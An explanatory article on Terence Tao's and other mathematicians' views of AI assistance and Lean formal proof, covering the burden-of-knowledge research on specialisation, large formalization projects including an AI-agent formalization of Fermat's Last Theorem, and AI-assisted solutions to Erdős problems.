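# Terence Tao and other mathematicians on AI assistance and formal proof

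## What keeps mathematicians in narrow subfields, and what did Tao expect machines to change?

Terence Tao is a mathematics professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, whose research runs from number theory to partial differential equations. He won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2006. Since 2023 he has argued that programs that check proofs and AI models that help write them will let mathematicians work in large teams and contribute to areas they have not mastered. Research mathematics has split into dozens of subfields, each with its own methods and literature, and most mathematicians publish in only a few. If Tao is right, machines will reduce how much a person must learn before adding something to an unfamiliar subfield. They may also produce results that fewer people understand.

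A proof is a chain of logical steps from axioms and known theorems to a new theorem. Mathematicians write proofs in prose mixed with equations and skip whatever an expert reader can supply, so checking a long proof requires someone who knows the area and has the time. A proof assistant is software that verifies every logical step, but someone must first rewrite the proof in the program's formal language, a process called formalization. Tao's projects use a proof assistant called Lean. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains definitions and theorems that users have already formalized, so people formalizing a new theorem don't have to start from the axioms. In a June 2024 interview, Scientific American's *AI Will Become Mathematicians' 'Co-Pilot'*, Tao said that Mathlib held the basic theorems of undergraduate mathematics and that a graduate-level library was still a dream.

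A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI model trained on text. It can write mathematics in prose or in Lean's language, but nothing in its design guarantees that the mathematics is right. An AI-assisted proof is one to which an AI system contributed something, such as a single step, a search, a formalization or the whole argument.

Mathematicians used computers long before modern AI. Tao (2024), in *Machine assisted proof*, recalls that Legendre and Gauss conjectured the Prime Number Theorem from tables compiled by human computers, and that Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer used early electronic computers to gather data on elliptic curves. In both cases the mathematicians used computers for calculation and did the reasoning themselves. Buzzard (2024), in *Mathematical Reasoning and the Computer*, asked whether computers would soon help with the reasoning too. By late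 2026 they had, since AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures, but this does not mean that a person now needs to know less.

### The burden of knowledge

Economists have a standard explanation for narrow careers, set out in Jones (2005), *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. The paper starts by observing that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge and that the frontier moves. Knowledge, unlike buildings, can't easily be handed to the next generation, because each newcomer has to absorb it at a limited rate in a limited life. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers must either study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower area, which makes them depend on colleagues who know the rest.

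Jones turns this into a small model. All knowledge lies around a circle, with depth D at every point. An innovator picks a place on the circle and a breadth b between 0 and 1, then learns an amount bD at an education cost of (bD)^ε, where ε is positive. Ideas then arrive at random. Each requires a breadth of expertise k, drawn from a probability distribution F, so the innovator can carry it out alone with probability F(b) and otherwise needs at least one partner. If D grows, an innovator who keeps b fixed pays more for an education, and one who cuts b to save on the cost needs partners more often. In the model, specialisation and teamwork increase over time, provided the burden grows fast enough. Jones tested the predictions on inventors and their patents. Per decade, age at first patent rose by 0.6 years, the size of American teams by 17%, and a measure of specialisation by 6%.

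Inventors are not mathematicians, but mathematics turns out to be a good place to look for the same pattern, because its literature carries unusually fine labels. The editors of Mathematical Reviews, the American Mathematical Society's database, assign every paper to one of 63 subfields and have changed the list little over the decades. Borjas and Doran, in *The Specialization of Scientists*, used these labels to follow individual careers. Authors who began in the late 1940s published in about 3.8 of the 63 subfields over their next thirty years. Those who began in the late 1970s published in 2.9. Moving into new territory also took longer: the average author who started between 1945 and 1956 reached a third subfield after 18 years, against about 30 years for those who started between 1969 and 1980. The later authors did not write fewer papers, and the narrowing survives when the economists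 control for output. (The database also takes in theoretical physics, theoretical economics and computer science, so "mathematician" has a generous meaning here.)

Data on age and teamwork support the same conclusion. Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, assembled a panel of 48,851 researchers who had published in ten leading mathematics journals over 64 years. The average age at a first paper in one of those journals, the number of coauthors per article and the number of references in single-author articles all rose significantly. The age figures come from a much smaller sample. In his doctoral thesis, *Die Last des Wissens*, Brendel (2018) could establish ages for only 840 mathematicians, about thirteen for each year of the study. He put their mean age at first article at 28.3 in 1950, 35.4 in 2012 and 33.4 in 2013. The two-year drop between 2012 and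 2013 is noise, but the long-term rise of roughly one year per decade appeared in every regression he ran.

None of these trends shows that accumulated knowledge is the cause. Mathematicians might publish later in top journals because more people compete for the space, or because academic careers have acquired more hurdles. After controlling for time, Brendel found no significant relation between how much prior work authors' papers drew on and their age at first publication. Borjas and Doran considered whether a larger profession rewards narrower specialists, as Adam Smith would have predicted. Comparing 44 countries, they estimated that the growth in the number of mathematicians between the 1950s and the 1990s would lower the average by only 0.14 subfields. That leaves most of the decline unexplained. They name the burden of knowledge as a likely cause but do not claim to have shown it.

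The best evidence on whether growing knowledge causes mathematicians to specialise and collaborate comes from the collapse of the Soviet Union. Soviet mathematicians had worked in near isolation and were far ahead in some subfields, such as operator theory, but much less so in others. When their work reached the West around 1990, it added a lot of knowledge to some subfields and little to the rest. Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013), in *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, compared the two groups, leaving out every paper with a Soviet author. In the subfields where the Soviets had been strong, the mean number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the twenty years before 1990 to 1.78 in the twenty years after. In the other subfields it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. With controls, the extra growth was 8%, and authors in the Soviet-rich subfields also became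 more specialised. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals. Few Soviet mathematicians emigrated to Japan, so competition for jobs is an unlikely explanation. A sudden addition to knowledge therefore does seem to push mathematicians towards teams and narrower work, but the effect is modest, and Agrawal and colleagues do not rule out other reasons for the long rise in collaboration.

Borjas and Doran found that specialisation over the first ten years of a career stopped rising around 1990 and then fell slightly, although the literature kept growing, which they attribute to coauthorship. The more authors a paper had, the more likely it was to take a given early-career author into a subfield where they had never published. But Mathematical Reviews classifies papers, not their authors, and Borjas and Doran warn that a mathematician on a fluid mechanics paper may have supplied a proof without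 learning any physics. Their regressions suggest that some of the learning is real, since authors who entered a subfield through teamwork were also more likely to return to it later on their own. Hulek and Teschke showed in *How do mathematicians publish?* (2023) that collaboration has spread to every area of mathematics, but from a low base. The average paper still had only about 2.2 authors in number theory and algebra, and in topology and geometry.

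A deeper objection is that new discoveries can replace old knowledge instead of adding to it. Astronomers after Copernicus did not have to master Ptolemy's epicycles before making their own advances. Jones allowed for this. He wrote the depth of knowledge as D = X^δ, where X is the economy's productivity, and did not assume that δ is positive. If new ideas simplify or displace old ones, the burden falls as knowledge advances. Outright displacement is rarer in mathematics than in astronomy, because a proved theorem stays proved, but simplification is fairly common. Symbolic algebra lets a schoolchild do in two lines what Greek geometers did with elaborate diagrams. The measurements above suggest that in the second half of the twentieth century knowledge accumulated faster than it was simplified or displaced, but they do not show that this must always be so.

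### What Tao forecast

Tao was interested in dividing up mathematical work before he was interested in AI. In January 2009 the British mathematician Timothy Gowers launched the Polymath Project, in which anyone could help solve a research problem in the comments of a blog. Quanta Magazine reports that Tao joined at once and thought the key was to find problems that break into simpler ones. The comment threads had no automatic way to check contributions.

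Tao's first dated forecast about AI appeared in *Embracing change and resetting expectations* in June 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4. He described giving the model the opening pages of a recent preprint and getting back half a dozen questions that an expert in the audience might ask. Its mathematics was often nonsense, but written so fluently that the stylistic clues he normally uses to spot a hopeless argument no longer worked, and he had to read line by line. Even so, the bad arguments tended to mention relevant concepts, and an expert could sometimes repair them into something correct. He predicted that AI of about 2026 would be a "trustworthy co-author" in mathematical research. People who repeat that phrase tend to leave out his two conditions, which were that users handle the AI properly and that developers connect it to proof checkers, internet search and symbolic calculation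 software.

A year later, Tao told Scientific American that within three years AI would be a "great co-pilot", to which a mathematician could hand a step that looked true but was hard to prove. Two AI researchers at Elon Musk's company xAI had told the interviewer they expected machines to surpass every human at finding proofs in two or three years. Tao thought that timetable a little aggressive. He added that if machines did learn to do present-day mathematics, people would move on to a higher kind, directing AIs that prove hundreds or thousands of theorems.

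He also expected formalization to stop being a chore. In 2024 it took about ten times as long as writing a proof the usual way, and he would formalize a result only when he had a particular reason to. He thought AI could bring that ratio below one. A mathematician would explain the argument to a chatbot, which would produce both the journal article and the Lean proof. AI systems have since written formal proofs of research results.

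Tao addressed the burden of knowledge most directly when the interviewer mentioned Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, who had once guessed that about ten people understood his work. Tao replied that everyone in an ordinary collaboration has to know nearly all the mathematics, but that a person can contribute to a formalization project "only knowing a piece of it". More than twenty people had just helped him formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. Each proved small steps, and he did not need to check their work line by line. He compared this to making a smartphone, which nobody could do alone starting from the ore.

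Tao was much less hopeful about AI as a source of ideas from other subfields. He said that one in ten of the connections a model might suggest would be interesting and the rest would be rubbish, which he called "almost worse than random". He suspected that this was partly due to the training data, because mathematicians publish the proof that worked and leave out the failed attempts and the conversations in which they share intuition.

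In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Tao tried it on research-style problems and, in a post excerpted by Willison (2024), compared the experience to advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". With plenty of hints o1 could reach a correct solution, but it did not produce the key ideas and made some serious mistakes. He also guessed that one or two more rounds of improvement, along with links to proof assistants and algebra software, might bring a model to the level of a competent student. The remark was widely repeated, and he felt it was misunderstood. In an October interview with The Atlantic, reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Tao on AI* (2024), he explained that he had meant how useful the model was as a research assistant for tedious work. Unlike a real student, who learns from failing at a task,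 o1 would apologise and then often return to the approach that had just failed.

In that October interview, his most ambitious proposal was that mathematicians, who now work like craftsmen making one toy at a time, could work more like a factory. He said projects rarely have more than five people because one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. A proof assistant removes the need to trust strangers, so a hundred people could take part, each specialising in one type of result. He called this "industrial-scale mathematics". Chatbots would translate between ordinary language and the strict language of the proof assistant. He wanted to take on wide, shallow questions that nobody had been able to attempt, and he had just started a project to work out which of some 4,000 algebraic equations imply which others. He did not recommend using this approach on the most famous open problems, because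 he doubted it would work and people were already studying them. He was too pessimistic about famous problems, since AI systems have gone on to settle several of them.

By 2025 Tao's tone was firmer. In *Machine assisted proof*, published in the Notices of the American Mathematical Society that January, he saw no reason why machines should not eventually take over pages of routine calculation. Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* objected that his phrasing made the technology seem to drive itself, when people decide what to build and adopt. The critic also disliked the title "project manager" for the person who coordinates a large collaboration. Tao has since moved some way towards the first complaint, at least in public. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, he told colleagues to set the rules for AI themselves, according to the Simons Foundation's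 *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). In the abstract of his August 2025 lecture, *Machine Assisted Proofs* (Tao, 2025), he had already described machines entering mathematical work in "more creative and substantive ways", though a year earlier he had called o1 unimaginative.

### Two routes across subfields

These forecasts conflate two ways of helping a mathematician work in an unfamiliar subfield. In the first, an organiser divides the proof of a theorem into small statements, contributors prove the ones they can, and Lean checks the results. In the second, a mathematician asks a model trained on the literature of every subfield to supply the missing technique or point out the connection. A person could use either method without the other, and they relieve different parts of the burden that Jones described.

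Dividing a proof among contributors makes collaboration easier but leaves everyone as narrow as before. Jones assumed, to keep his model simple, that assembling a team takes no effort. In mathematics it took a lot, if Tao is right that people could work only with colleagues whom they knew personally or whose work they could check line by line. Lean removes much of that effort for the contributors. It helps the organiser less, because the organiser must still know where to divide the theorem and how to state each piece. Lean confirms that a proof establishes its formal statement, but a human must judge whether that statement matches what the organiser meant. If each contributor understands only a piece and the project manager, as Tao told Scientific American, does not understand all the mathematics either, there may be nobody who does.

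Tao was not much troubled by this. He pointed out that mathematics is already too large for any one person to understand, and that mathematicians routinely rely on theorems they could not trace back to the axioms. He expected a new type of mathematician who would take an ugly machine proof and figure out how it works, for instance by deleting one of its ten hypotheses to see whether the conclusion still holds. That is a reasonable hope, but it means accepting that understanding may come after the proof, as a separate job.

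Asking a model could help more, because it could supply the breadth a mathematician lacks without the need for a partner. But the person asking is badly placed to judge the reply. A newcomer to the subfield may spend weeks on one bad suggestion, when an expert could reject nine in an afternoon, and Tao found that GPT-4 wrote fluently even when it was wrong. A proof assistant helps when the reply is a complete argument that a person or model can formalize, but it is of little use for checking a hint about where to look.

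OpenAI's *Terence Tao* (2026) reports that at a conference in early March 2026, Tao judged current models "ready for primetime" because in mathematics and theoretical physics they now save more time than they waste. OpenAI sells such models and had good reason to report this favorably, but the account gives concrete examples. Tao was using AI to write code, draw figures, run long calculations and find out quickly whether an odd idea was worth pursuing. Literature searches that had once taken him hours or weeks now took minutes and turned up relevant papers, whereas in 2024 nine in ten suggestions had been bad. He still considered the models assistants rather than peers, though he was speaking before most of that year's large AI proofs appeared. He also warned that they could produce polished arguments with a weak step hidden inside, and he proposed using Lean to check the proofs. AI had become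 useful roughly when his 2023 forecast of an AI co-author said it would, but its proofs still needed a proof checker before they could be trusted.

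## What did the Lean projects show about dividing up a proof?

Tao's plan for large collaborations depended on dividing a proof into pieces small enough for strangers to handle. He tried this in November 2023, and several groups have since used much the same procedure.

The organiser starts with a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits the proof into small linked steps, each tied to its Lean code. Someone then writes the definitions and the statement of each step in Lean, with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean keeps warning that these proofs are missing but lets later steps use the statements, so volunteers can work in any order. The blueprint software, which the mathematician Patrick Massot developed in 2020, draws a graph of which steps depend on which and colours the finished ones green. A volunteer claims an open step so that nobody duplicates the work, then replaces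 the "sorry" with a proof and submits the code. If Lean accepts it and a reviewer has no objection, an organiser merges it into the shared project.

Lean lets a project grow beyond Tao's usual five people because its kernel, a small program, checks every deduction, no matter who wrote it. A stranger who makes a mistake loses some time, but the mistake does not get into the proof.

### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture

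Tao's test case was a theorem about lists of 0s and 1s, all of the same length, added entry by entry with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. Take a set A of such lists and add every pair. As Quanta Magazine's *‘A-Team’ of Math Proves a Critical Link Between Addition and Sets* explains, a random set of 1,000 lists produces about 500,000 different sums. If A is a subgroup, every sum is already in A. The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa (PFR) conjecture concerns the sets in between. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved that if A has at most k times as many sums as elements, then about k¹² shifted copies of some subgroup no larger than A will cover it. A set with few sums is therefore always close to having the structure of a subgroup. The number k¹² can be enormous, but the conjecture is called "polynomial" because this bound is a fixed power of k and does not grow exponentially.

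The four posted their 33-page paper on 9 November 2023. Tao began the formalization a few days later with about 25 volunteers, and Lean accepted the complete proof on 5 December. That day Tao (2023) opened a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, where he estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He had spent most of his time organizing the blueprint and coordinating people. He thought many contributors had completed their subtasks without understanding the whole proof, or even working in roughly the same field.

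Rémy Degenne wrote more than 5,000 lines without working on the main argument. They all dealt with entropy, a measure of the information in a random variable, which the paper covers briefly in an appendix. Similarly, Tao noticed that the interesting mathematics was fairly easy to formalize, and that the steps a mathematician would call obvious took longest.

So people did contribute to additive combinatorics without knowing the field, but they relied on other expertise. Yaël Dillies, who got the project running in 48 hours, called the number of probability experts in the Lean community instrumental. Floris van Doorn praised a blueprint so detailed that an outsider could formalize a single lemma from it, "at least for a Lean expert". Learning Lean also takes time.

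Massot doubted that the method would scale. He wrote that if Scholze or Tao launches a project, fifteen people join at once, and "it simply doesn't work otherwise". A formalization of one case of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished the same week, had progressed much more slowly because it didn't attract as many people. He also pointed out that mathematicians had posted at least 2,000 new papers online during the three weeks it took to formalize this one.

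### Twenty-two million small questions

The PFR volunteers worked from a finished proof. In September 2024 Tao launched the Equational Theories Project to find out whether a crowd could also divide up unanswered questions.

The questions are about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ∘ that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A law is an equation that holds for every choice of elements, such as the commutative law x∘y = y∘x or the associative law x∘(y∘z) = (x∘y)∘z. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. For every ordered pair of different laws, the project asked whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. There are 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 such possible implications.

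A single example is enough to refute an implication. Let 0∘0 = 1, 0∘1 = 1∘0 = 1 and 1∘1 = 0 on the set {0,1}. This operation is commutative because 0∘1 = 1∘0, but it is not associative, since (0∘0)∘1 = 1∘1 = 0 while 0∘(0∘1) = 0∘1 = 1. Commutativity therefore does not imply associativity. Associativity does not imply commutativity either. If x∘y is always x, the operation is associative because both ways of bracketing three elements give the first one, but it is not commutative, since 0∘1 = 0 and 1∘0 = 1. Anyone can find such a table by hand, and Lean can check it.

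A single table refutes every implication from a law it satisfies to a law it breaks, so computers could settle the easy cases in bulk. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that about 37% of the implications are true and 63% are false. The project searched all magmas with up to four elements and found 524 tables that together refute 13.6 million implications. For the true implications, it relied on automated theorem provers, which are older programs that search for a proof by applying logical rules and do not learn from text. Only 10,657 of the true implications needed a direct proof, because the rest follow by chaining or by reversing the order of the operation. People proved a very small number by hand. Because one table could settle thousands of cases, dividing the total into percentages for people, provers and AI would mean little.

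People mostly supplied ideas for handling whole families of cases. One was to try operations of the form x∘y = ax + by, which turn a law into equations for a and b. For example, no magma with two, three or four elements satisfies the law x = y∘(((x∘y)∘x)∘y), so the search of small tables could not find a counterexample to any implication from it. But the law holds for x∘y = x + 7y modulo 11, because the right-hand side becomes 56x + 22y, which equals x modulo 11. Under the same operation, x∘x is 8x, which equals x only when x is 0, so the law does not imply x = x∘x.

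No general method worked on perhaps two dozen of the false implications, which needed delicate constructions of their own. The hardest took several months, and several contributors wrote its formal proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. LLMs were of little use on these hard cases and suggested nothing the participants had not already thought of. Elsewhere, ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, and models helped to write the project's web tools. These were the public models of 2024 and early 2025, which are a poor guide to later ones. The project finished its main task on 14 April 2025. When the paper appeared that December, one implication and its mirror image were still open in a related question about finite magmas only.

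More than fifty people took part, including some with no graduate training in mathematics and some mathematicians who had never used a proof assistant. This is the best evidence that Tao's method can open research to amateurs as well as to professionals from other subfields. But the organisers had picked the topic because it suited a large group. It required little beyond a general familiarity with abstract algebra, and anyone could work on a few implications without understanding the others. The organisers still had to grasp the big picture and make technical decisions, a role Bolan and colleagues compare to that of the principal investigator on a large experiment. Tao had kept the list of claimed tasks by hand in the PFR project, but this time the process was automated, and a volunteer could claim a task by commenting on a web page.

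### Subjects that are harder to split

Harmonic analysis is a harder test because its proofs assume a lot of technique. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that the Fourier series of a square-integrable periodic function, which represents the function as a sum of simple waves, converges to the function at almost every point. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes how 28 people formalized a broad generalisation of the theorem between June 2024 and July 2025. The project drew that many people without a leader as well known as Tao or Scholze, but it took about a year, compared with three weeks for PFR.

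The group started with a 30-page proof written for experts. After briefly trying to formalize it directly, they concluded that outsiders would get stuck on the routine arguments it left out. Specialists therefore wrote a much longer blueprint of 179 lemmas, designed so that someone who knew no harmonic analysis could understand the proof of a lemma by reading only that lemma and whatever it cited.

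The specialists had introduced most of the known errors when they filled in the details of the original paper. Contributors could usually fix them on their own, for instance by adding a missing hypothesis, but a few lemmas needed someone who understood the strategy of the whole proof. One argument assumed that two cubes overlapped when they might not. Fixing this required an extra condition on a pair of balls, and someone then had to make sure that the condition held wherever the proof used the lemma. Becker and colleagues write that next time they would ask a harmonic analyst to watch the chat forum regularly.

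Work on the Lean proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become less common among larger numbers, went much faster when trained people took it on. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, software engineers with a few free hours at the weekend had been making slow but steady progress through the proof's blueprint. In June 2025 the foundation brought 57 graduate students, postdocs and other early-career researchers to New York for two weeks, and they finished working through it in five eight-hour days during the second week.

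How well a proof can be divided also depends on how much earlier mathematics it relies on. In the PFR discussion, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, remarked that a combinatorics paper may stay fairly close to the axioms, while a new paper in algebraic number theory can depend on thousands of pages of earlier work. A proof's length is therefore a poor guide to how much work it takes to formalize. Tao notes that a large team took about eighteen months to formalize a ten-page proof by Scholze and Dustin Clausen because its prerequisites were so extensive. When Buzzard set out to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024, he expected to need at least five years.

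### AI agents take over the lemmas

In June 2024 Tao estimated that formalizing a proof took about twenty times as much effort as writing it informally (he told Scientific American ten times), and he expected AI to help bring that ratio below one. A later project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem tested this forecast. The theorem says that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic began using dozens of agents running its Claude models to formalize the theorem. They finished in eleven days, with 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib.

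The agents needed much the same organisation as human volunteers. Their early attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of statements and their dependencies. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, designed the platform so that people and AI agents could take on tasks in parallel. Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before others tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

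According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people contributed almost nothing during the run beyond writing the one-line statement of the theorem, occasionally commenting on priorities and offering encouragement. But Claude drew on a great deal of earlier human work. It followed a published exposition of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and the earlier formalization of a special case.

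If Tao's ratio counts only human hours, this run brought it far below one, at least for a theorem whose proof was already in print. If it also counts computing, the published figures are not enough to calculate it, because Anthropic reports how much text the model generated (about six billion tokens, or word fragments) but not the price. A smaller trial suggests that such work can be affordable. In three days, Anthropic researchers using three personal subscriptions had agents formalize Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Anthropic has an interest in such results, but Buzzard, whose own project Claude had overtaken, reviewed the Fermat proof and agreed that it assumed nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

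*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a similar project for a famous theorem other than Fermat's. When the work began, Mathlib lacked much of the necessary geometric analysis. In *Lean Pool*, Ilin (2026) presents an archive of 211 formalization projects, of which AI wrote 102, people wrote 70 and the two together wrote 39. AI also wrote most of the paper, including that breakdown. In 2023 Massot worried that formalization could not keep up with the literature, but the slow part now is human review. Mathlib's reviewers scrutinize new material carefully before accepting it, and most of Claude's 13 million lines are not in a form they would accept.

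### What Lean leaves to people

Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Loreaux and Ballard (2023) joked about this on the Lean forum, where Jireh Loreaux posted a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that used a hidden instruction to make every power equal to 1. The equation then becomes 1 + 1 = 1, which is false, so it has no solutions. Lean would be right to accept this proof, even though it has nothing to do with Fermat's theorem. *AIProver* (2026) describes a system for formalizing research papers that therefore uses Lean to check the logic and a separate judge to check whether the formal theorem means the same as the original.

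A person needs to check only the final statement and the definitions behind it. A misstated intermediate lemma may be useless, but it cannot make the final theorem false. In the Carleson project, the final statement and its definitions fill 170 lines out of about 35,600. For Fermat there was a single line, which a program compared with the version already in Mathlib. The risk of missing a mistake is greater when a theorem is new and its definitions are unfamiliar, because only people who know the subfield can spot a subtle one.

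Lean itself can also be wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* revealed a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1 that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as correct. The bug has since been patched. The usual defence is to also run a proof through separately written checkers, and Anthropic had used two.

Until recently, someone also had to understand a whole proof to write its blueprint. In the Fermat run, Claude's agents divided up the proof, so the person in charge could give guidance as general as saying that a particular theorem should be done soon. This reduces what an organiser must know, but only where experts have already written out the argument for the agents to follow.

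Volunteers could contribute without learning the subfield, and often they didn't learn it. The Carleson blueprint seldom explained how a lemma fitted into the whole proof, since nobody needed to know that to prove the lemma. Massot hoped that students would learn from blueprints, and one hobbyist in the PFR discussion said that Lean had been their first way back into mathematics since college. But a person can prove that a function is measurable without learning any harmonic analysis. AI agents can now prove many of these lemmas too, which leaves fewer of the tasks that let non-specialists contribute to PFR. The remaining tasks, such as deciding what is worth formalizing and whether a definition captures the right idea, mostly require people who know the subject.

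## What have AI-assisted proofs achieved, and how much expertise did their users need?

A Lean project starts from an existing proof, or at least a list of precise questions. AI systems can also search for the proof, and since 2025 people with very different amounts of training have used them to settle open problems.

### Tao's own experiments

Tao's largest experiment used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for mathematical objects by writing programs. The user supplies a program that scores candidate objects. An LLM writes many variants of a search program, the system runs each for a fixed time, and the LLM modifies some of the variants that scored best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano et al., 2025), which Tao coauthored, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, mostly from analysis, combinatorics and geometry. It matched the best known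 result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others. Setting up a problem usually took a few hours at most.

One of the problems is to make Kakeya sets as small as possible. These sets contain a line in every direction, in a finite version of space whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a slightly smaller construction than the published ones for infinitely many primes. A second DeepMind system, Deep Think, proved a formula for its size, and a third, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves, which belong to a different part of mathematics. AlphaProof couldn't handle that argument, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

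They also found that AlphaEvolve "always performed much better" when its user was an expert on the problem. In one test they asked it for a small Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya set, in a plane of q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out roughly q log q points. After they told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, far more when q is large, it soon found such sets. In three dimensions AlphaEvolve produced a promising but complicated construction, which the mathematicians simplified by hand into a better one. Tao wrote a separate paper about the result.

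Erdős problem 1026 involved more people and more tools. Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website with a discussion thread for each. In 1975 Erdős asked, rather vaguely, how large the sum of a monotone subsequence (one whose terms only rise or only fall) can be. Visitors to the site made the question precise: given n different positive numbers that add up to 1, in any order, what is the largest total c(n) that a monotone subsequence can always reach? For three numbers the answer is 2/3, because any two of them form a monotone subsequence and the two largest add up to at least 2/3.

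Tao described what happened next on his blog in December 2025. Boris Alexeev gave the problem to Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, and it proved that c(k²) = 1/k. Tao then used AlphaEvolve to look for the worst sequences for other small values of n, and guessed a general formula from the output. Another participant, Lawrence Wu, connected the problem to another Erdős question, about packing squares into a larger square.

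A person connected the sequence problem to square packing, while AI systems proved a special case and supplied the data. Each number x in the sequence corresponds to a square of side x. The square's right edge is at the largest sum of a rising subsequence that ends in x, and its top edge is at the largest sum of a falling one. The later of any two numbers extends either a rising or a falling subsequence that ends in the earlier one, so their squares cannot overlap. All the squares fit inside a box whose side is the largest monotone sum, so a limit on how much total side length fits in a box gives a lower bound on that sum. A literature search found the necessary packing result in a 2024 paper by Jineon Baek, Junnosuke Koizumi and Takahiro Ueoro, and that settled the formula.

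### Erdős problems and amateurs

The first big announcement about AI and Erdős problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because the model had only found published solutions that he did not know about. Weil deleted the post.

Erdős Problem 728 was the first that mathematicians accepted as solved autonomously by AI. Erdős and three coauthors had asked how large a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a+b−n)!. The solution shows that it can be about any fixed multiple of log n, even when a and b are both well below n. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) explains the proof, which reduces the problem to finding a number m for which the binomial coefficient C(m+k, k) divides C(2m, m). By Kummer's theorem, the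 number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 3 is 11 in binary, and adding 11 to 11 produces two carries, so 2 divides C(6, 3) = 20 exactly twice. The proof shows that most numbers m in a long interval have enough large digits to force many carries for every small prime. Few of them have a number just above them that is divisible by an unusually high power of a prime, so some m works for all primes at once.

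The user was Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate at Cambridge. On 4 January 2026 he posted a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. Other visitors to Bloom's site pointed out that the proof answered only one reading of an ambiguous question. Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the reading the visitors had agreed on, and two days after his first post Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version. He did not supply any mathematical ideas. A participant known as KoishiChan, who had often found older solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched the literature and found no earlier solution to this one.

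But the method was already known. Carl Pomerance, an expert on such divisibility questions, replied that modifying his own earlier argument should give a similar result, and he wrote it up. Tao remarked that AI was using existing methods, as in earlier cases, and that the problem had gone unsolved partly because Erdős had misstated it. No one had worked out what he probably meant until the previous few months. Tao was more interested in how quickly AI could now write and rewrite an explanation of the proof. Sothanaphan wrote his readable version with a lot of help from ChatGPT, then checked it by hand.

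A few months later Liam Price, who was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics, pasted another Erdős problem into GPT-5.4 Pro. It concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős scored each set by adding up 1/(n log n) over its members n. He conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford, who had proved a related Erdős conjecture in his doctoral thesis, had tried this one and got stuck.

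According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI*, Price knew none of this history and used a single prompt. He thought the answer looked right and sent it to Barreto, who realised that it was important and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said an expert had to work out what it meant. He and Tao have since shortened it. Tao said that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, whereas the model used a formula well known in neighbouring areas. In 2024, he had doubted that AI could supply this kind of connection between subfields. He also suspected that the problem was easier than people had thought.

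Barath (2026), in *Student Ideates with AI on a Longstanding Math Problem*, describes a similar case. Benjamin Grayzel, a student at Dartmouth College, used AI to solve an open problem and explained the solution in a blog post. He hopes the tools will allow "citizen mathematicians", people with basic training but no advanced expertise, to make real contributions. He also admits that it is hard to tell an AI system's own ideas from help it finds in the literature.

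Even experts can lose track of what their tools have proved. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) reports that ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle formalized it. The mathematicians then noticed a mistake in ChatGPT's draft, which confused them because Lean had already accepted the result. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had changed a definition and repaired the argument.

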